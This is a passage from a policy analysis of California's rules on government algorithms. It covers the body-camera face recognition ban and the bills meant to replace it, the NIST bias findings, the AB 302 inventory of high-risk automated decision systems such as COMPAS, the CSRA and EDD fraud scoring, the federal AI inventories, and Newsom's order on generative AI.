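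The size of the database also matters, as it did with Rite Aid's watchlist. The test compared 120 lawmakers with 25,000 photographs, which made 3 million comparisons. If each of the 26 misidentified lawmakers matched one photograph, the software was wrong about once in every 115,000 comparisons. Amazon's advice to use a stricter threshold would have improved the ACLU's result. But even if it cut the error rate a hundredfold, a search of 2.5 million photographs would still wrongly match about one innocent person in five.

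### What NIST found

NIST published a much larger study on December 19, 2019, ten weeks after Governor Newsom signed the ban. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million pictures of 8.49 million people. The pictures came from arrests, visa applications, immigration applications and border crossings. Amazon had not submitted Rekognition for testing.

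The researchers measured false negatives, in which an algorithm fails to match two pictures of the same person, and false positives, in which it matches pictures of two different people. False negative rates usually differed between groups by a factor of less than three, but false positive rates often differed by a factor of 10 to more than 100. In good-quality immigration photographs, African and East Asian faces produced the most false positives, a pattern the FTC later cited in its policy statement on biometric data. But several algorithms developed in China did well on East Asian faces. In American arrest photographs, Native Americans had the highest false positive rates, and women had higher rates than men.

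These findings were about algorithms from 2019 and did not apply to all of them. Some of the most accurate algorithms for searching a database had no detectable difference in false positives between groups. The Assembly committee's 2023 analysis said that people of color were "up to 100 times more likely" to be misidentified than white men, but did not mention these exceptions. It also cited research on software that guesses a person's gender, which is a different technology from face recognition.

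Later tests still find large gaps between groups in some products, so a police department's choice of product matters a great deal. In examples that NIST published in December 2025, one algorithm had a false positive rate about 200 times higher for East Asian women than for European women. In another example, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women. Part of the difference came from the test database, which held more than three times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women and so offered more chances for a false positive, but that can't explain a 200-fold gap. Bad photography can't explain it either, because false positives vary between groups even when the pictures are good, according to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*. One possible cause is that a developer trained the algorithm on too few faces from a group.

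The 2019 study also shows why the argument over Amazon's threshold matters less for detective work. Investigators often use no threshold, so the software returns a fixed number of candidates, perhaps 50, even if the person is not in the database. An officer must then choose among them, and Grother and colleagues cite evidence that people's ability to compare faces varies widely and is often poor. A threshold would matter more for a body camera that sent live alerts.

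Body cameras also produce poor pictures, partly because their wide-angle lenses distort faces. A 2020 dissertation at Purdue University found error rates as high as 100 percent when the wearer was moving. The committee used this to argue for a ban, but it did not separate missed matches, which make a system less useful to police, from false matches, which can lead them to the wrong person.

### The police case and the three-year compromise

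At the June 2019 hearing, police lobbyists argued that it was too early to ban a technology that was still improving, Courthouse News reported. They said that a match could not establish probable cause for an arrest, and a lobbyist for the Los Angeles police union offered to work with Ting on limits to continuous live scanning. Police groups also wanted to use face recognition to identify suspects and find missing people. Lou Turriaga, a director of the union, gave the example of abducted children, according to the Tenth Amendment Center (2019), an advocacy group that favored the bill. The final act made no exception for finding abducted children, although this was probably the police groups' best example, because an officer who checked on the wrong child would usually do less harm than one who arrested the wrong person.

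The ban had little immediate effect on police, since hardly any of them were using face recognition in body cameras. Axon, a leading maker of the cameras, had decided in June 2019 that the technology was not reliable enough to add. Ting argued that it was better to act early because it is easier to stop a system before agencies have bought it.

Ting had proposed a permanent ban, which the Assembly passed by 45 votes to 17 in May. The Senate first amended it to expire in 2027, then moved the expiry date up to January 1, 2023. Ting said the time limit was a response to senators who wanted to revisit the subject if the technology improved. Even with the limit, the sheriffs' association opposed the bill, which passed the Senate by 22 votes to 15, one vote more than it needed.

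### San Francisco's ban and its approval procedure

San Francisco had gone further in May 2019, when it became the first American city to ban police use of face recognition. Its ordinance stopped city departments from using the technology on pictures from any source, so a detective could not use it on a shop's footage either. The ordinance did not apply to private businesses such as Rite Aid, which used face recognition in its pharmacies.

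For other surveillance tools, such as license plate readers, the ordinance created an approval procedure. A department had to write a policy for the tool and report on its likely effects, and the city's elected Board of Supervisors had to approve the policy in public. Police who want to use a banned technology must get the law changed, however good their safeguards are, while an approval procedure lets them make their case for a particular tool and lets elected officials attach conditions or refuse.

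Requiring approval has one clear advantage even for people who would prefer a ban, because police must disclose what they want to use. The Los Angeles police had at times denied using face recognition at all. But a board can approve an intrusive tool as easily as a harmless one, and voters can weaken the procedure. In March 2024, San Francisco voters allowed police to use a new surveillance technology for up to a year before submitting a policy.

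California requires local approval at a public meeting before an agency acquires equipment that intercepts cell phone communications. A 2017 bill, SB 21, would have required locally approved policies for police surveillance technology in general, but it died in committee.

Both approaches need enforcement. San Francisco police may have got around the city's ban in a 2020 gun case by having another agency run the search, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 642* (2023). The committee also pointed to widespread disregard of the state's rules on license plate readers.

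### Two bills to replace the ban

In 2022 State Senator Steven Bradford tried to make the ban indefinite with SB 1038. ACLU California Action's *SB 1038 FAQ* (2022) stressed that the bill would not affect other uses of face recognition. The bill failed in the Senate. Senate staff had found no evidence that the ban significantly hampered police, but this is weak support for renewing the ban because most departments had never used the banned technology and so could not have noticed its absence.

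The ban expired on schedule, and two Democrats proposed different replacements in 2023. Lori Wilson's AB 1034 would have restored it. Ting, who had written the original ban, instead proposed in AB 642 to regulate police use of face recognition on images from any source. He argued that police were using the technology without limits and that the state could not wait another year to set them.

| | AB 1034 | AB 642, as of April 2023 |
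|---|---|---|
| Body camera footage | Banned until January 1, 2027 | Allowed under the same rules as other pictures |
| Other pictures | No new rules | Allowed for suspected felons, people under arrest, missing or dead people, and emergencies |
| Arrests and searches | No new rules | A match could not be the only basis |
| Lawsuits | Court orders only | Damages of at least $50,000 per violation |
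| Main opponents | Over 20 police organizations | Over 50 civil rights and social justice organizations |

Police groups opposed AB 1034 for the same reasons as in 2019. They initially supported AB 642, when Assemblymember Ting's office (2023) described a fairly short list of rules on warrants, testing, written policies and annual reports. By late April, 18 law enforcement organizations had withdrawn their support. The committee did not report why, but the damages are a likely reason, along with new duties to delete some arrest photographs and tell arrested people how police had used the software.

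Civil liberties groups thought AB 642 would authorize far more surveillance than it prevented. Under the bill, officers could not identify people "solely" because they were exercising constitutional rights, but they could use face recognition in an emergency that threatened death or serious injury. The committee warned that an officer could scan a whole protest by saying someone might get hurt. The bill would also have allowed live face recognition through body cameras, which Ting's own ban had prevented.

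The accuracy rule was weaker than it sounded. Police could use only software that had scored 98 percent for true positives in NIST tests. The committee explained that software could pass by including the right person in a list of 50 candidates. The score also did not measure what happened when the right person was not in the database. One algorithm that scored 99 percent had a false positive rate more than twice as high for Black men as for white men.

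Robert Williams, a Black man from the Detroit area, wrote to the committee that the bill would not have protected him. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested him for stealing watches and held him for 30 hours. Software had matched a blurry picture from a store camera to his driver's license photo. Police knew the match was only a lead, and they showed a set of photographs to a security consultant who had watched the video but never seen the thief in person. She picked Williams. Her choice gave police a second piece of evidence, so a rule against relying only on a match might not have stopped them. A stronger rule would require evidence that does not depend on the match, such as phone location records or a fingerprint.

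At least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States had been tied to false matches by March 2026, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. The true number may be higher, because police often do not mention that they used the software. Williams's case is good evidence for regulating face recognition, but it supports AB 1215 only indirectly. The picture came from a store camera, so the California ban would have allowed the search.

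### The law after the ban

Neither bill passed. Cagle (2023) wrote in *Progress in the Fight Against Face Surveillance* that the ACLU put "all our muscle" into defeating AB 642, and the bill formally died in February 2024. Ting tried again that year with AB 1814, a narrower bill to stop police from relying on a face recognition match alone, but it did not become law.

AB 1034 came closer. The Assembly committee cut its term from ten years to three so that lawmakers could review the technology sooner, and the full Assembly passed it with 41 votes, the minimum needed. In September 2023, Senator Steve Glazer had it moved to the inactive file, according to LegiScan's *CA AB1034*. The following August, legislators replaced its contents with a measure on labor lawsuits in the construction industry, according to the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1034* (2024).

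As of late 2026, California appears to have no statewide law specifically restricting police use of face recognition, on body cameras or elsewhere. Police must still respect constitutional limits on searches and arrests, the state's constitutional right to privacy, and the bans in cities such as San Francisco, Oakland and Berkeley. Axon, which makes body cameras, no longer rules out face recognition. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that use it.

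## Public inventories of the algorithms government uses

Legislators can't regulate an algorithm if they don't know an agency is using it. On October 13, 2023, Governor Newsom signed AB 302, which requires California's technology department to list the state's high-risk automated decision systems. The department's first list, in January 2025, was empty, although state prisons had been scoring inmates with software for years. The second, in June 2026, listed six systems in use. AB 302 does not restrict any of them. Its supporters saw it as a first step toward further rules, most of which California has not passed.

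### What agencies have to report

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 302* (2023) defines an automated decision system as a process that uses AI, statistics or data analysis to produce a score, classification or recommendation that assists or replaces a human decision and materially affects people. The definition excludes spam filters, calculators and databases. A system is high-risk if the decision has "a legal or similarly significant effect". The act gives housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice as examples.

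The California Department of Technology's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of software that ranks job applicants for an employee who relies on the ranking to reject some of them. The system is high-risk because it assists the decision, even though the employee makes it.

State departments, offices, divisions and bureaus must report, along with the California State University, the Board of Parole Hearings and the licensing boards under the Department of Consumer Affairs. The courts, the Legislature, the University of California and most other boards are exempt. Cities, counties and school districts are also exempt, so the inventory leaves out local police and the county agencies that score defendants before trial.

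For each high-risk system, the inventory must describe:

- the decisions it can make or support, the intended benefits and the alternatives;
- the results of any research on how well the system and the alternatives work;
- the categories of data it uses, including personal information;
- any measures against security failures, errors and bias, such as accuracy tests, audits or a way to contest a decision.

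The act asks only for the measures in place, "if any", so an agency that has never tested its system for bias can comply by leaving that part blank. The act does not ban any system or penalize an agency that fails to report one. The inventory must also cover systems that agencies are still developing, buying or considering, so a complete one would give legislators some time to object. The technology department must report to two legislative committees every year until January 1, 2029.

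### The bills that asked for more

AB 13, a 2021 bill by Assemblymember Ed Chau, combined an inventory with a check on what the state bought. A company that wanted to sell the state a high-risk system would have explained in an impact assessment how the system worked, how the company had tested it for errors and bias, and whether it might harm some groups more than others. Chau first made the assessments mandatory, then changed the bill so that agencies would only "encourage" them, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 13 (Chau)* (2021).

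Twenty-eight business groups still opposed the bill. They thought that a bidder who skipped the assessment would lose the contract, and that one who completed it might have to admit possible civil rights violations. The committee's staff pointed out that making the assessment mandatory would solve the first problem. The second objection is more of an argument for the bill, since a state agency should want to know about such violations before it signs a contract. The groups also complained, more fairly, that nobody could tell which software the definition covered. CalChamber Alert reported in *CalChamber, Coalitions Stop Privacy Proposals Having Unintended Consequences* that the bill had stalled for the year. Legislators later replaced its text with a bill on another subject.

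The Greenlining Institute, an advocacy group that had sponsored AB 13, then sponsored AB 302, which kept the earlier bill's inventory but dropped its assessments. AB 302 had no known opposition and passed the Assembly 79–0, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 302 (Ward)* (2023).

Two later bills that would have gone further failed. SB 892 would have stopped state agencies from buying automated decision systems until the technology department had written a purchasing standard. Newsom vetoed it in 2024, saying that it would delay technology projects and make them more expensive, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 719 (Cabaldon)* (2026). Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 2930 died on the Senate floor that August, according to CalMatters' *AB 2930* (2024).

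Her next bill, AB 1018, would have made both businesses and public agencies tell people when an algorithm helped make an important decision about them, and let them correct errors and appeal. Developers would have had to assess their systems and submit to outside audits. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 1018* (2025) collected cost estimates from the agencies:

- Local governments might together have paid hundreds of millions of dollars a year.
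- The University of California's health system expected to pay $42 million at first and about $24 million a year after that.
- The State Water Board expected costs in the millions each year, partly because it thought the definition might cover Excel workbooks.
- The Judicial Council expected costs in the hundreds of millions a year. CalMatters (2025) gave its estimate as up to $300 million.

These estimates came from the agencies that would have had to do the work, and some were guessing at what the bill covered. The Judicial Council also worried that the developers of pretrial risk tools, including the state of Virginia, would not bother to comply with a California law, so the courts could lose the tools altogether. The Senate put the bill on hold in September 2025, and the bill was still waiting for a floor vote in January 2026.

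### From no systems to six

For the first inventory, the technology department asked 204 agencies about their systems. The 198 that answered reported no high-risk systems (California Department of Technology, 2025). Jonathan Porat, the state's chief technology officer, told the news site CalMatters that his department did not know which algorithms agencies used and relied on the agencies to report them accurately. Agencies also had to interpret the definition of a high-risk system themselves. In its written instructions, the department tells agencies that need help with this to contact their own lawyers.

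An unclear definition is a weak explanation for the empty list. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 302 (Ward)* (2023) had named COMPAS as a scoring tool that California's prisons used. The bill's author, Chris Ward, had given unemployment fraud detection as another example. In 2025 the prisons department told legislative staff that it used nothing it considered an automated decision system, but it then named COMPAS and other risk tools and warned of significant costs if AB 1018 applied to them.

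An unnamed source told CalMatters that an empty inventory was impossible to reconcile with estimates that checking the state's algorithms would cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Part of the gap exists because the largest estimates for AB 1018 came from courts and local governments, which do not report under AB 302. The prisons department does report under AB 302, so this does not explain its share of the gap.

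The second report, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory*, came out in June 2026, more than five months late. The department surveyed 182 agencies, of which 175 answered and seven had exceptions. The number surveyed fell from 204 mainly because the department counted the California State University as one agency instead of listing its campuses separately. Four agencies reported eight systems, six of them in use.

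| System in use | Agency | What it produces | What it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Corrections and Rehabilitation (the prisons department) | A profile of a prisoner's needs, partly from a 74-question interview | Treatment and training |
| California Static Risk Assessment (CSRA) | Corrections and Rehabilitation | A risk score from 1 to 5 | Places in programs, supervision on parole |
| Parole Violation and Disposition Tracking System | Corrections and Rehabilitation | A suggested level of sanction, or advice to end or continue parole | Penalties and time on parole |
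| Proctorio | California State University | A rating of suspicious behavior during online exams | Accusations of cheating |
| Turnitin's AI writing detector | California State University | An estimate of whether AI wrote an assignment | Accusations of cheating |
| Thomson Reuters fraud detector | Employment Development Department | A rating of low, medium or high risk | Unemployment benefits |

The Department of Cannabis Control was developing the seventh, which uses an OpenAI model to judge whether packaging might appeal to children. The eighth was a chatbot that screened job applications in a trial at one State University campus. The university ended the trial in October 2025.

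The entries are most useful where agencies admit a weakness. The university acknowledges that Turnitin's detector can wrongly flag students, especially non-native English speakers, and says a person must review every flagged assignment before any discipline. But it does not say how often the detector is wrong. The university lists no accuracy test for Proctorio, which tracks students' faces and gaze and records sound in the room.

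Most of the systems were not new. The prisons had used COMPAS for at least a decade, according to Piedmont Exedra's *California admits using high-risk AI*, a reprint of a CalMatters story. The technology department attributed the higher count to closer checking, including meetings with agencies. This explanation is incomplete, because the department describes interviewing agencies that had reported a system, not those that had answered no. The prisons, the university and the employment department must have changed their answers before those interviews, probably partly because of a year of publicity about the empty list.

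The interviews clearly did take systems off the list. Six agencies withdrew seven entries, and the technology department agreed with all of them:

- Caltrans, the transportation department, withdrew two tools for general road research, which made no decisions about individuals.
- The Institute for Regenerative Medicine withdrew cybersecurity software.
- The California Science Center withdrew a system whose automated decision features it had switched off.
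- The Department of Finance withdrew a tool for analyzing bills.
- Health Care Access and Information withdrew a funding website that used no AI or statistics to decide who was eligible.
- The Department of Rehabilitation, which helps disabled people find work, withdrew "Case Services Data Analytics and Modeling", saying that it only compiled data.

Most of these reasons are convincing. The last is hard to judge from outside because the name suggests more than a database and the published explanation is only a few sentences long.

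### A prison score with few ways to appeal

The CSRA predicts whether someone will be arrested for a felony within three years of release to parole. Software calculates a score from the person's age, gender and criminal record, using the state's arrest and prosecution files. A score of 1 means low risk and 5 means a high risk of violence.

Suppose a prisoner named Daniel scores 5 on the CSRA. He cannot join the Male Community Reentry Program, which lets prisoners serve the last part of their sentence in a facility outside prison. When he gets parole, he goes straight into the "High Control" category of supervision. If he breaks a parole condition, his CSRA score helps determine the suggested sanction. The score also counts when his parole agent considers ending his parole early. The inventory lists the CSRA and the parole system separately, but a mistake in the CSRA carries over into the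 parole system.

Suppose the mistake is a felony conviction belonging to another man with the same name. The prisons department cannot change an automated CSRA score, so Daniel has to appeal to the county that reported the conviction and get it to correct the record. If staff had worked out his score by hand, he could have appealed within the department.

If Daniel's record is accurate, he has even less to appeal. Perhaps his violent offenses are 20 years old and he has since earned a degree in prison. The CSRA doesn't include education or behavior in custody, so the degree would not affect his score. A counselor can override a COMPAS score based on a very old crime, and parole agents can depart from the parole system's recommendations if they give reasons. The department describes no similar exception to the ban on joining the reentry program. AB 302 covers systems that "assist or replace"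 human decisions, and in Daniel's case the CSRA comes close to replacing the decision.

The department says the CSRA is faster and more consistent than scoring by hand, and directs limited resources to those who need them most. People with moderate or high scores often get priority for job training and similar programs, so a high score can help a prisoner as well as hurt him. The exclusion from the reentry program is therefore harder to understand, because a person likely to commit another crime presumably needs a supervised return to ordinary life. The danger to the public is an obvious reason for caution, but a case-by-case review could take it into account.

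The inventory also does not give readers the evidence to judge the score. The department reports that the University of California, Irvine, revalidated the automated scoring, and that both institutions would run the calculation separately to check it before an update. Comparing the results shows whether the software adds up the points correctly, but not whether people who score 5 are much more dangerous than people who score 4. The inventory does not include rearrest rates by score or results by race. SB 36, by contrast, requires local agencies to publish studies of both accuracy and bias for their pretrial tools.

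### The unemployment claims that California stopped

California's worst recent experience with such a system came during the pandemic, when claims for unemployment benefits soared and so did fraud, much of it by people using stolen identities. State officials later put the losses at about $20 billion. The Employment Development Department hired Thomson Reuters to score claims for signs of fraud. Between Christmas and New Year's in 2020, it paused benefits on 1.1 million claims. About 600,000 of them later proved legitimate, according to a state analysis that CalMatters cites. (The 2026 news story gives 600,000 as the number of paused claims, which seems to confuse the two figures.)

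So at least 55 percent of the paused claims were genuine. The true share was probably higher, because some honest claimants must have given up or failed to find the right documents in time. The risk ratings could still have been much better than chance, since fraud was unusually common that year. Even so, they may have been accurate enough to justify asking for a copy of a driver's license but not to justify stopping someone's income.

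If each claim was worth $300 a week and the checks took four weeks, the state would have withheld $720 million from the 600,000 people it owed, and at most $600 million from the other 500,000. The first group would eventually get its money, but it might come too late to pay the rent. With more time, the department could have paused only the riskiest claims and kept paying the others while it checked them.

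In 2025 the department would not tell CalMatters whether it still used the system, because it did not want to help criminals. A year later it published a general description of the system in the inventory, so it could presumably have done the same in the first inventory. The system compares claimants' details with outside databases, using data that include criminal records and the location of mobile devices, and then sorts claims by risk. The department says that people review all the results, and that a high rating supports a request for more information. A claimant whom the department finds ineligible can appeal to an administrative law judge.

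The inventory does not state whether payments stop while the claimant responds, which was the main problem in 2020. Someone whose payments are only on hold has no decision to appeal to a judge. The department says it tracks false positives but gives no figures. It promises a "thorough analysis" if it detects bias but does not describe a regular test for it.

According to the Senate committee's 2023 analysis of AB 302, Michigan's automated system wrongly accused 40,000 people of unemployment fraud between 2013 and 2015, and less than 8 percent of the charges held up on appeal. Because the analysis cited this case, legislators probably had this kind of system in mind when they voted for the inventory.

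### First step or dead end?

Victoria Copeland of UCLA and Stevie Glaberson of Georgetown Law think AB 302 was a mistake in principle. After the first report, they asked the technology department for the data behind it and received a single spreadsheet with "no" beside every agency, as they wrote in CalMatters' *Why California’s AI transparency law for state government use was destined to fail*.

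They name two systems that are still missing. One is the Uniformity Assessment System, which they say has led to cuts in home care for disabled people. The other sorts patients in Medi-Cal, the state's health program for people with low incomes, by risk and by whether they use too few services. Both affect health care or something close to it, so the state ought at least to explain why it left them out. The inventory also has no tax system, although Ward had said in 2023 that agencies used automated systems to detect fraud in tax filings. The technology department gives "tax-related" systems as an example of those outside the six areas that the act names, but unemployment insurance is outside them too, and the department listed that.

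CalMatters also noted that the inventory omitted the State University's ChatGPT contract and several trials of generative AI, which writes text or makes images. Those omissions are easier to defend, because an assistant that drafts memos does not normally score people or recommend decisions about them.

Copeland and Glaberson's more fundamental objection is that an inventory entrenches the systems it lists. They argue that creating one presumes agencies may use the systems and requires an expensive bureaucracy to describe them, and that their use then seems normal. They cite New York City, where the police responded to a surveillance disclosure law with vague descriptions and found loopholes in it.

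The evidence from California does not really support this. COMPAS was well established before anyone listed it, and a yearly survey is hardly an expensive bureaucracy. But they are right that disclosure can become a substitute for regulation. Legislators passed the inventory bill without opposition, while nearly every bill that would have restricted the systems failed. The California Senate's *SB 1248* (2026) would have barred state agencies from denying someone a service solely because of an automated result, but a Senate committee shelved it in May 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1248* (2026).

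Supporters of an inventory argue that legislators need facts to write sensible rules. The Assembly committee called it a "critical first step" in 2023, and the Senate committee later described its purpose as transparency before further regulation. The 2026 report gives some support to this view. A legislator who reads it can see that a prisoner with a CSRA score of 5 has no obvious way around the exclusion, and could write a one-paragraph bill to create one. A better inventory would also make it harder for agencies to tell one committee that they have no such systems and another that regulating them would be very expensive. But AB 302 has been law for three years, and legislators have not yet passed any legislation based on its findings.

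The reports may also end before that happens. State Senator Christopher Cabaldon's SB 719 would have extended them to 2032. An early draft, included in CalMatters' *SB 719* (2026), would also have exempted some systems that check eligibility for social services, if a person reviewed every case before a refusal. The Senate passed a version with only the extension 39 to 0 in January 2026, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 719* (2026). Legislators then replaced the entire text with rules on remote tracking of cars, and Newsom signed that version on June 30. The summary on GovBuddy's *SB 719* (2026) still described the extension in August, but the signed text below it does not mention algorithms. The last report is therefore still due before January 1, 2029.

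### The federal inventories

Federal agencies had to start listing their uses of AI earlier. Executive Order 13960, which President Trump signed in December 2020, required them to publish an inventory every year. It covered nearly any use of AI, with exceptions for classified or sensitive uses, national security, research, and AI inside common commercial products. Agencies could list a system without having to call it dangerous, a question California's agencies had struggled with. But the lists were also long, and a tool for sorting email could appear beside one for judging benefit claims.

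Many agencies ignored the order at first. In December 2022 the Stanford researchers Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho found that roughly half or more of the agencies had not published an inventory. A year later the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reviewed 23 large ones. Twenty reported a total of about 1,200 current or planned uses, and three reported none. Only five of the 20 gave complete information about every use. The GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, which then had to respond. AB 302 does not provide for such an outside review, though California's legislature could ask the state auditor for one.

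In December 2022, Congress made the inventories a statutory requirement for five years. In March 2024, the White House budget office under Biden told agencies to identify the uses that affected people's rights or safety and to meet minimum standards for them. That December, agencies reported more than 1,700 uses and marked 227 of them, or about 13 percent, as affecting rights or safety.

The Trump administration replaced the 2024 memo in April 2025 but kept much of its structure. Agencies must still publish yearly inventories and mark "high-impact" uses. They had until April 2026 to test those systems, assess their effects, arrange human oversight and give people a way to appeal. An agency must stop using a system that does not meet the standards unless its own chief AI officer grants a waiver. The waiver is a large loophole, and agencies still decide what counts as high-impact. Even so,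 a federal agency that lists a risky system takes on duties to the people it affects, while a California agency only has to report the system.

### Newsom's order on generative AI

On September 6, 2023, five weeks before he signed AB 302, Newsom issued Executive Order N-12-23 on the state's use of generative AI. It applied to the departments under his authority. Officials had 60 days to report on the benefits and risks, until January 2024 to write guidelines for buying and using the technology, and until March 2024 to set up secure environments for trials. They had until July 2024 to produce guidance on how such tools might affect vulnerable communities, and until January 2025 to update the state's contract terms.

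The first two documents came out within weeks of their deadlines, the report in late November 2023 and the purchasing guidelines in March 2024. The report warned that generative AI could give convincing but false answers, or different answers to the same question, and that employees might trust it too much.

Under the guidelines, a department has to identify the problem to solve before it looks for a generative AI product. Its chief information officer assesses the risk on a standard form, and the department must consult the technology department if the risk is moderate or high. Bidders must disclose any generative AI in what they sell. This matters because software companies often add it to products that an agency bought for another reason. Staff must have training and must keep monitoring the system after the purchase.

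These rules are closer than AB 302 to what AB 13 had proposed, because they require someone to examine the risks before the state commits to a system. For the cannabis packaging tool, the Department of Cannabis Control completed a risk assessment, which the technology department reviewed. The cannabis department also compared the tool's answers with those of its inspectors on hundreds of images and found them "very comparable", but it did not publish an error rate.

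In May 2024 the state announced its first trials, paying each company $1. A year later Newsom announced tools to help with traffic safety and to assist the employees who answer businesses' tax questions. The state also tested Poppy, a general assistant for state workers, with input from 67 departments, and planned to begin offering it across the government in July 2026.

The order also required an inventory of high-risk uses of generative AI, but the public has not seen it. The technology department refused to give CalMatters a copy, and Vitaliy Panych, the state's chief information security officer, called disclosure an unnecessary security risk. That might justify withholding technical details, but hardly the systems' names and purposes, information of the kind the department publishes under AB 302. The two lists use different definitions of "high-risk", according to the department's instructions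 to agencies, so a system on the secret list may not appear on the public one. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and his successor could publish the list or revoke the order without asking the legislature.
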